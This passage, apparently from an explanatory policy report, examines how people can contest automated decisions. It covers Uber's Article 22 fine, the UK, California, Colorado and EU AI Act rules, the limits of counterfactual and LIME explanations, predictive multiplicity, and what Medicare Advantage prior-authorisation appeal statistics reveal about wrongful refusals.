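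Uber also argued that the decisions affected few people, since only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That number excludes other years and everyone whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, and the authority has published no total. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that, and the maximum is 4%.

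Uber has appealed. In a notice of 8 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board wrote that Uber had stopped the violations and that there was no final court decision. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, whose organisation PersonalData.io helped them obtain their data, told Reuters that the organisation was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

The fine shows that a regulator will enforce Article 22 against a large company, but it is a weak test of the argument about nominal reviewers because the authority found no human involvement and so didn't have to decide how much would have been enough. If Uber shows on appeal that employees took part in the permanent deactivations, the court will have to ask what they contributed, as the Amsterdam judges did in 2023.

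Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". Uber, by contrast, defends its current policies by pointing to both human reviews and the chance to dispute a suspension. If someone checks the evidence before a suspension takes effect, the driver may avoid a period of earning nothing on the app while she disputes it.

### Britain, California and Colorado

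Newer laws outside the EU depend more on review after the decision. The UK kept its own version of Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell people about the decisions, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

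According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), UK organisations can now use their own "legitimate interests" to justify automated decisions, but EU law doesn't allow this. The firm cautions that Uber's process might still have been illegal in the UK, because the safeguards still apply.

The Act covers reviewers who are involved in name only, because it treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". This test used to appear only in guidance. Organisations applying it must consider how far profiling determined the decision. The ICO drew up new guidance for these rules in 2026, but ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

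California's privacy regulator issued the state's rules, and businesses that already use such software must comply from January 2027. The rules cover decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare if software replaces or "substantially replaces" a human decision-maker. An earlier draft also covered software that only "substantially facilitated" a human decision, but the regulator dropped that provision in 2025.

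A decision falls outside the rules only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition comes closer than the others to what the Allegheny study suggests reviewers need, because it requires them to look beyond the output.

A Californian business must tell people about the software before using it on them, and must let them opt out unless it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer need not offer job applicants either option if it uses the software only to assess whether they can do the job, and has made sure that the software works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A filter that performs well on average could therefore misread a blind applicant's CV, and the applicant could have no right to ask a person to read it.

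Colorado's 2026 Act, which is due to apply from January 2027, covers software that materially influences a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't take a decision outside the law, however carefully that person reviews it. The business must notify people that it uses the software and, if the decision goes against them, send a further notice describing the software's role. People can ask the business to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, but the business only has to provide this review where doing so is "commercially reasonable".

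| | EU, Article 22 | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in listed fields | Software materially influences a decision in listed fields |
| Notice | Information about the system's logic and consequences | Information about the decision | Before use | Before use and after an unfavourable decision |
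| Human who takes a decision outside the rule | One with real influence, according to courts and regulators | One whose involvement is meaningful | One who understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | None |
| Human review | Before the decision, or on request if the contract or consent exception applies | On request | On appeal, if the business offers this in place of an opt-out | On request, where commercially reasonable |
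| Deadline | One month to respond to a request, with an extension of two | None set in the safeguards themselves | 15 business days to stop using the software after an opt-out | 30 days to send notice of an unfavourable decision |

Aisha's right to human review depends on what triggers each law. If her loan officer merely clicks through a list of refusals, she should have rights under all four laws, provided she can find out what he did. But he might instead spend ten minutes on her file, understand the score and have full authority to reject it, yet miss the mistake because the debts on the record look real. That is probably enough human involvement to take the decision outside the rules in the EU, the UK and California, which treat a careful first review as a reason not to require a second. Only Colorado's law would still cover her.

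Colorado's right to human review applies more widely, but the duty is weaker because review is required only where it is "commercially reasonable". The state's earlier law, passed in 2024 and replaced before it took effect, would have required human review of an appeal where "technically feasible". A lender can almost always find someone to read a file, so that condition would have excused few refusals to review. Whether review is commercially reasonable depends on cost, so a lender could argue that half an hour of an employee's time costs more than it would earn from a small loan. An employer with thousands of applicants could make the same argument about each of them. Organisations also have the most reason to automate these decisions. The rules proposed under the Act are not final, so the limits of "commercially reasonable" remain unsettled.

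Nigeria and Kenya have stayed closer to the European model. Nairametrics notes that Nigeria's Data Protection Act 2023 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, and the right to obtain human intervention and contest such decisions. PPC Land reports that in 2026 Kenya's regulator adopted a requirement that challenges go to a human with the authority to reverse the result.

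### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems for certain uses it classes as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

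The National Law Review points out that these duties can apply even where a human formally makes the final decision, so an employer can't avoid them by having a recruiter approve the software's list. They don't generally require a person to check each decision, so an employer might meet the general duty through a supervisor who monitors the system and can intervene. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

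Article 14 does not give a refused applicant a right to have someone review her case. That right has to come from Article 22 or another law. She can complain to a regulator that the employer has broken the rules, and the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The EU has postponed the oversight duties for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

That postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission presented in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. Another part of the package would rewrite Article 22. The new text would set out when organisations may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and consent would remain, but an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

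At present, Aisha could argue that full automation isn't necessary for her mortgage, since the bank has loan officers who could decide. The proposal would defeat that argument, but if the bank relied on the contract exception, she could still ask for human intervention and contest the refusal. In practice, the EU would move closer to the UK's approach of letting software decide first and people object afterwards.

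PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed text. It might have, because Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers required automatic suspensions. But Uber would still have had to offer safeguards, and the finding that it didn't inform drivers properly rests on a different article of the GDPR. The proposal had not changed the law by November 2026, when Mills & Reeve still described the existing Article 22 as the rule that companies in the EU must follow.

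## Does an explanation give grounds for a challenge?

A refused applicant with a right to object also needs grounds for an objection. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, which state a small change in the facts that would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might write, "You would have got the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher." They argued that this would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different one in future. A bank can produce a counterfactual easily and without revealing how its model works, and a customer can understand it without knowing statistics. According to Huang and Grote, counterfactuals have since become the standard way to help people understand a model's decisions about them.

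A counterfactual could help someone with their next application, but it may not help them contest a past refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals and other common explanations cannot show that a particular refusal was wrong.

### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank's software refuses Marta a loan of €1,344. The figures in her counterfactual and LIME explanations below come from a test by Freiesleben and colleagues. They used 1,000 German credit records to train and test a model, then explained its refusal of one applicant. They took their Anchor from a simpler model, so we are only assuming that it fits Marta too.

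To find a counterfactual, a program changes the facts in Marta's application and looks for the smallest change that turns the refusal into an approval. Here, that change is asking for €38 more, for a total of €1,382.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, estimates how each fact counted for or against her. It makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs the model on each, and fits the results with a simple formula that gives every fact a weight. A positive weight means that a higher value goes with a better chance of approval among applications like hers. The weight for the loan amount was about +0.06, so asking for more money helped.

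An Anchor is a rule that settles the model's decision almost regardless of the other facts. Under Marta's Anchor, the model refuses people who have little money in their current account and want more than 31 months to repay. In the test, 83 training records fitted this rule, and the model refused every one.

Marta would probably find all of this strange. Lenders don't usually prefer people who ask for more, and two applications that differ by €38 are practically the same. She also thinks her large savings should outweigh a low current account balance. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that explanations support a challenge in this way, by letting people compare them with their own sense of how such decisions should work.

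The example is extreme because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately made the model so complex that it fitted accidents in its training data, then picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The model was right about 68% of the people it was tested on, while approving everybody would have been right about 70%. A competent lender's explanations would usually look more sensible, so Marta would have less to object to.

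### Wrong by the bank's own standard

Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it matches the outcome the bank cares about. Refusing Marta is normatively correct only if she would have failed to repay. They call a decision epistemically correct if it follows from applying the bank's 80% threshold to the true chance of repayment among people with her details.

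The difference can be large. If 75% of people with Marta's details repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, even though three in four people refused on that basis would have repaid. The strict loan officer's 85 refusals were ambiguous in the same way.

Let y be 1 if Marta would repay and 0 if not, x her true details, p(x) the true chance that someone with those details repays, and τ the threshold, here 0.8. The normatively correct decision is to approve if y is 1. The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) is greater than τ. The bank knows neither y nor p(x), so its software compares τ with an estimated chance of repayment based on the details in its records. The decision can therefore be wrong because of a poor estimate or poor records.

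Both definitions hold the bank to its own aims. Marta might also think that an 80% threshold is too strict, or that current accounts shouldn't count, but Freiesleben and colleagues set such complaints aside. They then distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversing a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What it means in Marta's case | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
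| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | People with her true details repay often enough to meet the threshold | Corrected data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes the wrong decision about her or someone very like her | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound expectation |
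| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone very like her, though every decision may be right | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound expectation |

The counterfactual does not give Marta sufficient grounds to challenge her refusal. If two people whose applications differ by €38 should get the same decision, the software makes a mistake when it refuses one and approves the other, but the mistake may be the approval. The bank could answer her complaint by refusing both.

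Freiesleben and colleagues prove this with an artificial example. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their chance of repaying, and the bank wants to approve everyone with a score of at least 0.5. Its faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The model correctly rejects an applicant at 0.2. She learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26, where the model approves people it should reject.

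A LIME weight gives even weaker grounds for a challenge. In the same example, the model's estimate falls as the score rises around 0.6, when it should rise. But the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so someone with a score of 0.6 can get a backward weight and still get the right decision. A backward weight also proves that the model is inaccurate only if LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough. Otherwise, the error may be in the formula.

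The argument is less convincing for Anchors. If Marta is right that anyone with savings like hers should get a loan, then her refusal is wrong by the bank's standard, and she doesn't need an Anchor to show it. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the rule of thumb covers some people close to the applicant but not the applicant herself. In practice, the bank would dispute Marta's rule, because someone with large savings may have even larger debts, and an Anchor can't help her defend the rule.

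Expectations like hers are often mistaken. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old applicant can be alike in every other way, but only the older one can legally sign the contract. Very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment, so a model may be correct to give applicants with such incomes lower scores.

### Enough to reopen the case?

Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to start a review. Marta's €38 might well meet that standard, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. But Huang and Grote are also pessimistic, because the applicant may never receive the counterfactual that would help her.

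Many counterfactuals can be true at once. Marta would have got the loan if she had asked for €38 more, and perhaps also if she had chosen a shorter term or been a man. Evidence that her sex alone changed the result could be enough to demand a reversal, but a program that searches for the smallest change would report the €38. A bank could also choose to show her a counterfactual that gives her no grounds for a challenge.

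Checking for discrimination takes many counterfactuals, because traits can matter in combination. Changing only Marta's sex or only her nationality might make no difference, while changing both would get her the loan. Even if each trait has only one alternative, three traits give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

The same counterfactual can also help one person and not another, depending on what else they can prove. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. The counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if he had scored better. To turn that into a complaint of discrimination, he also had to show that his condition had lowered his score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. An applicant with the same score and explanation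 but no such reports would have had a much weaker case.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model several questions of their choosing. Marta could ask, for example, what would have happened if she were a man, then if she had a different nationality. A caseworker with legal and statistical knowledge could help her choose. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Caseworkers also cost money, and Huang and Grote do not settle how much expense is reasonable.

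Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to question the model, but they assume that both sides have the same aim. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so if Marta can show that she will, it should be willing to change its decision. They acknowledge that the two sides' interests differ in many real disputes, and that it is then unclear who should supply the evidence. Huang and Grote start from the assumption that interests conflict, which seems more realistic because a bank has little reason to pay for a process that uncovers its own mistakes.

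### Evidence about the applicant

Marta has a much stronger case if the bank used wrong information. Its records might include a court judgment against someone else with her name, or describe her as unemployed when she has since found work. If she proves the correct details, the bank can run the model again with them. If the answer changes, the refusal was epistemically wrong, provided that the model is right about people with those details. The bank can hardly dispute that condition without casting doubt on the model it relies on.

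For this she needs to see the record and find out what the model would decide if the record were corrected. A standard explanation provides neither. A counterfactual would reveal the error only by luck. Aisha, the mortgage applicant who had paid off her debts, would notice something wrong if her counterfactual concerned debts, but not if it concerned her income. Huang and Grote agree that it would be easier and more reliable for the bank to show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

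Other relevant facts may be missing from the model. Suppose Marta has just signed a permanent contract for a better-paid job, but the application form has no place to say so. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if considering it would reverse the decision. They compare it to the drafts and handwritten notes a student might use to answer an accusation of cheating. The refusal may be right for people with Marta's recorded details but wrong for those who also have such a contract.

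An ordinary explanation can help here because it may show her which facts to bring. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that his risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual proves nothing by itself, but seeing it lets him explain why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him, provided he has enough medical knowledge to make the connection.

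Freiesleben and colleagues show mathematically that using more facts never increases the expected number of mistakes, as long as the model makes the best possible use of them. That is a reason to consider Marta's contract, but it doesn't settle how much weight the contract deserves. She will submit only facts that help her, so the bank has reason to ask what she has left out. The bank also has no model that includes the contract, so someone has to judge how much the contract raises her chance of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation. Even then, some applicants who would repay have no evidence to offer. The researchers give the example of a person with poor prospects who later wins the lottery.

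### A hundred models and one applicant

Training a model involves many choices. Some reflect what the bank knows about lending, some are made out of habit, and some are arbitrary, such as the random number that sets the starting point. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The bank uses only one of these models, so whether Marta gets a loan may depend on which one it chose.

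Suppose the bank repeats its training process 100 times with new random choices, and all 100 models meet its standard of accuracy. Of these, 35 would grant Marta's loan and 65 would refuse it. If the epistemically correct decision is to approve her, 65 of the models are wrong. If it is to refuse her, 35 are wrong. At least 35 are wrong in either case, so a model drawn at random has at least a 35% chance of misjudging her. Freiesleben and colleagues state the general rule as follows:

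P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

The rule assumes that the bank's record of Marta is accurate, that the bank drew its models at random, and that it has no good reason to think the model it used is better than the others. The 35% is an estimate from a sample of models, and such estimates tend to be slightly too low.

This does not mean that Marta's refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong. That figure applies to a randomly drawn model whose decision is not yet known, and Marta already knows that the bank's model refused her. If refusal is the correct decision for people with her details, the bank used one of the 65 models that get it right. The split doesn't show whether refusal is correct, and most of the models would have refused her too.

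Agreement among the models wouldn't prove the bank right, either. If all 100 refused Marta, the minimum chance of error would be zero, but they were all trained on the same records, and a fault in those records could make them all wrong.

The bank could also remove the disagreement without learning anything more about Marta, by training 100 models on the same data and following the majority. If it repeated this with 100 new models, it would almost certainly refuse her again, so the lower bound would fall to nearly zero. The 35% therefore measures how much her loan depended on arbitrary choices in the bank's original procedure. She could fairly complain about that, but it doesn't show that she is a good risk.

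Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. That seems too strong for a split like Marta's, which is a better reason to have someone examine her file. How useful that examination would be depends on why the models disagree. Their estimates may all lie close to the 80% threshold, in which case Marta is a borderline applicant. Or they may range from very low to very high because the training data contain few people like her, in which case further information could make a real difference.

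All of this would burden the bank, which would have to train many models that meet its standards, answer what-if questions that might expose business secrets, and consider whatever evidence applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest may mean nothing without such help, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

### Feeling fairly treated

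Explanations can make a process seem fairer without helping anyone win a challenge. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports an experiment in which 267 people read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan. The story varied at random in whether Kim received an explanation, which gave the weight of each fact along with counterfactuals, and whether a bank employee checked the cases in which the software was unsure. It also varied in whether Kim could contest the refusal, either by sending new information to the same decision-maker or by having a different person decide again.

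Participants thought the bank had informed Kim more fairly when Kim got an explanation, and that the procedure was fairer when Kim could contest the result. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either rating. Participants seemed to value the right to contest about as much whether or not Kim had an explanation to base a challenge on, so a bank might get credit for offering an appeal that its customers have little chance of winning.

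Participants felt that Kim had little say, even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express views during the process at −1.84 without a right to contest. The rating rose to −0.81 if Kim could send new information and to −0.65 if a different person would decide, but it never became positive.

In a smaller study before the experiment, the researchers asked 58 people what they would want to contest. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors behind the decision or the weight given to them, and ten objected to the use of AI. Many people would apparently challenge the bank's method, even if the bank had applied it to them correctly. None of the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend would help with that complaint.

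Human involvement mattered more in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, in which Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that uses software to detect illegal holiday rentals. Participants considered the decision-maker more able and more benevolent when a civil servant used the software's output to make the final decision than when the software decided alone. Those who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity highly also tended to find the process fair. The results may differ from those of the loan experiment because the subject was different, or because the civil servant judged every reported property while Kim's bank employee saw only doubtful cases.

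Before that experiment, the researchers interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to holidaymakers. One objected that a 35-square-metre flat and a complaint from a neighbour didn't prove an illegal rental. The host could see what the software had relied on, but wanted proof of the offence.

Participants in a study by Yurrita and colleagues of what people need to contest a decision asked for help making sense of the information and support in making the challenge. Yurrita Semperena adds that a few would not have read the information sheet about the system if the interview hadn't required it. Some found something to object to only after reading it. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so people with less education might need more help.

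Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that explanations should also cover why an organisation developed and adopted the system. That would help people who want to dispute the factors themselves, but it wouldn't tell Marta whether the model had misjudged her.

None of these studies measured whether a challenge succeeded. Kim was fictional, and no bank reconsidered a real loan. The results are evidence about what makes people accept a process, but many people can accept a process that leaves most wrongful refusals uncorrected.

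### What the law requires organisations to explain

The main European ruling on explanations concerns a mobile operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit insufficient. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data.

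The explanation has to be intelligible, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

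The Court reasoned that people need an explanation in order to contest a decision. But by Freiesleben and colleagues' argument, the kind of explanation it suggested can't show that the decision was wrong. Marta would do better to combine the explanation with her right to a copy of her data, so that she could look for errors in the record.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably gives her more. It lets people express their point of view about a fully automated decision, which could include submitting facts the model left out. They also suggest that a right to understand the decision could cover what-if questions and information about predictive multiplicity. The Court's ruling doesn't go that far.

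If a loan officer had a real influence on the decision, these GDPR rights might not apply to Marta. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would then be more useful, because it covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, even when a person makes the final choice. She could ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and it doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider.

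Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. It is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed to December 2027, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so it is unclear whether Marta could rely on it before that date.

Large language models make decisions harder to explain, a problem the Dutch data protection authority addressed in a 2026 draft. A bank could have such a model write down why it refused Marta, but the text might not match what determined the output. The bank could still change one fact in her application and run the model again to see whether the result changes. It should also run the unchanged application several times, because the model can give different answers to the same input. If some of those runs ended in approval, Marta would have better grounds for a review than any reason the model had written.

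## What do appeals reveal about refusals?

US health insurance is a good place to test whether most refusals are wrong when most appeals succeed, because the government requires many insurers to count their refusals, the appeals against them and the results.

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, regardless of how much care the insurer covers. This gives the insurer a financial reason to refuse to pay for treatment. Nearly every Medicare Advantage member needs prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it.

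### What 4.1 million refusals can tell us

The most complete figures are in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, used data that insurers submitted to the government. In 2024, insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. In a partial refusal, an insurer might approve only 10 of the 14 therapy sessions a doctor asked for. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (the appeal rate), and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals (the overturn rate).

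Insurers report these figures as totals for each contract they have with the government, and the totals don't separate refusals by software from refusals by a nurse or doctor. So we can't use them to tell whether software or clinicians make more mistakes.

An appeal rate of 11.5% means about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. Successful appeals therefore account for 9.3% of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093). The insurers upheld roughly 90,000 refusals on appeal, and nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million.

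Suppose for now that every reversed refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right. If u is the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong, then the wrongful share of all refusals, W, is:

W = 0.093 + 0.885 × u

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Share of all refusals that were wrong | Number of wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 380,000 |
| 10% | 18.1% | 740,000 |
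| 50% | 53.5% | 2.2 million |
| 80.7%, the same as among appeals | 80.7% | 3.3 million |
| All | 97.8% | 4.0 million |

Quoting the overturn rate as an error rate in effect assumes the fourth row, while an insurer that points out how few of its refusals are reversed assumes the first. The data don't support one assumption over the other, because the outcome is missing for most of the people refused. The same problem occurs with selective labels, where a bank learns only whether the people it accepted repay.

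### Why a reversal may not mean a mistake

Even 9.3% isn't a firm minimum. Suppose a doctor requests a powered wheelchair for a patient but forgets to enclose the examination notes. The insurer refuses, the doctor appeals with the notes attached, and the insurer approves the wheelchair. This counts as a reversal in the statistics, although the refusal was correct given the papers the insurer had. KFF gives missing documents as one possible reason for the high overturn rate. If missing documents explained half of the reversals, the minimum would fall to about 4.6%.

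But a refusal may still have been wrong even if the insurer received new documents before it was overturned. The US health department's Office of Inspector General describes one such case in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). An insurer refused a scan for an 81-year-old woman with womb cancer, and her doctor got it approved five weeks later by appealing and sending more information. Doctors who reviewed the file for the Inspector General found that the original request had already contained enough information. In another case, an insurer asked for records it already had of a patient's earlier treatment.

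An insurer may also reverse a refusal on appeal without thinking it made a mistake. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and if the reviewer disagrees, the insurer's official quality rating suffers. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might therefore prefer to reverse the refusals people contest, while still saving money on everyone who doesn't appeal.

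Upheld refusals may be wrong too, since the insurer is judging its own decision. Unless we assume that every reversal is right and every upheld refusal is justified, the appeal figures alone are compatible with almost any error rate.

### People who appeal and people who don't

A patient whose insurer refuses to cover a treatment can appeal, pay for it herself or go without. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* draws on calls to the advocacy group's helpline, nearly a third of which concerned denials last year. Some callers don't know how to begin an appeal, some can't wait for the result, and some face several refusals at once. They all found and called the helpline, so they may be better placed than many patients who never appeal.

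Doctors probably put more effort into appeals they expect to win, which would make the unappealed refusals less likely to be wrong. But a patient who is too ill or confused to appeal may have an excellent case. Unappealed refusals could therefore be wrong more or less often than appealed ones, and the difference could vary by treatment.

Care after a hospital stay is a good example. The table uses KFF's summary of two June 2026 Inspector General reports, which cover requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024. Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke, and skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy. The last two columns use the same arithmetic as before.

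| | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed | Possible wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 17% to 99% |

Out of every 1,000 requests of each type, insurers refused and then reversed about 84 for long-term care hospitals, 72 for rehabilitation and 21 for nursing facilities. A patient who needed a long-term care hospital was therefore about four times as likely to have to win an appeal to get in as one who needed a nursing facility. Nursing-facility appeals succeeded at a much higher rate, but that rate doesn't account for how often insurers refused requests, and they refused nursing-facility requests much less often.

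Appeal and overturn rates also vary by insurer. KFF found that in 2024 members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of refusals and members of CVS Health's plans appealed 19.9%. Overturn rates ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. The published percentages don't show whether Centene makes more mistakes, corrects them more readily or receives stronger appeals.

### The figures for 2025

A federal rule now requires insurers to post some of these percentages on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects the first set, for 2025. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and 10% of urgent ones, and they reversed 67% of the standard refusals that people appealed. In 2024, they refused 7.7% of requests and reversed 80.7% of appealed refusals, but KFF measured the two years differently,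 so the gap may not reflect a real rise in refusals or fall in successful appeals.

The 2025 figures cover six large insurers that together have 69% of Medicare Advantage members, and the overturn rate leaves out urgent requests. KFF weighted the 2025 averages by each insurer's number of members, whereas the 2024 refusal rate is all refusals divided by all requests.

Weighting alone can change the combined refusal rate of two insurers. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and refused 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and refused 4.2%. For every 1,000 members, UnitedHealth therefore refused 128 of 1,000 requests and Elevance refused 126 of 3,000. If we take 1,000 members from each insurer, the refusal rate is 6.4% when we pool their requests and 8.5% when we average the two insurers' rates.

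The rule also lets insurers omit the number of appeals, so nobody can use this set to work out what share of all refusals they reversed in 2025. An insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate does not have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

Comparing programmes within 2025 is more informative. Insurers overturned 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither programme automatically sends upheld refusals to an outside reviewer. The Inspector General has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more closely. If that is right, the lower overturn rates in the other two programmes may mean that insurers there uphold more mistaken refusals.

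### Checking refusals that nobody appealed

The Inspector General's 2022 report avoids the problem by examining refusals whether or not anyone had appealed. The reviewers drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and another 250 refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received. They discarded 70 of the 500 as unsuitable, for example because the request was for an extra benefit that traditional Medicare doesn't cover.

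Specialists in medical billing compared each file with the rules the insurer had cited. When a case depended on medical need, a doctor read the patient's records. If the doctor thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three doctors discussed it, and the finding stood only if they agreed.

The Inspector General estimated that 13.3% of the prior authorisation refusals were for treatment that met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.9% to 19.3%. The reviewers also depended on records from the insurers and couldn't rule out that some were missing. Even so, the interval is much narrower than the range of 9.3% to 97.8%, and it is far below the overturn rate. The estimate is for a year before 2024.

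The report also counted how many of these mistakes the insurers had corrected within three months. Mistaken refusals that had been reversed made up 2.8% of all refusals, and those still in place made up 10.5%, so roughly four in five mistakes remained uncorrected. Insurers had reversed every sampled mistake that somebody appealed, but most people with a winning case didn't appeal.

Two patients in the sample show the difference. One, aged 69, still had pain and weakness in a hand five months after a fall. The other, aged 64, had a pacemaker, chest pain and shortness of breath. Their insurers refused the first an MRI scan and the second a CT scan because neither had had an X-ray beforehand, which Medicare's rules don't require. The first refusal was reversed on appeal. The second still stood three months later, although the Inspector General's doctors thought the scan, estimated to cost $150,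 was needed to rule out a life-threatening aneurysm.

We can roughly guess how many mistakes go uncorrected. KFF puts the appeal rate for 2019 at 7.5%. If the uncorrected mistakes were all among the other 92.5%, about one unappealed refusal in nine was wrong. At that rate, about 400,000 of the 3.6 million unappealed refusals in 2024 would have been wrong, slightly more than the number of refusals that insurers reversed. The true number could be very different, because the error rate comes from a single week in 2019 and the rules have changed since.

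The review also suggests that some of the refusals insurers reversed had not been mistakes. Insurers overturned 86,193 of about 1.5 million prior authorisation refusals in 2018, or nearly 6%. That is twice the 2.8% of refusals that reviewers found both mistaken and reversed the following year. The gap may partly be chance, since the 2.8% has a confidence interval of 1.4% to 5.7%. But we would also expect a gap if some appeals succeeded because of new documents, or because the insurer preferred not to argue.

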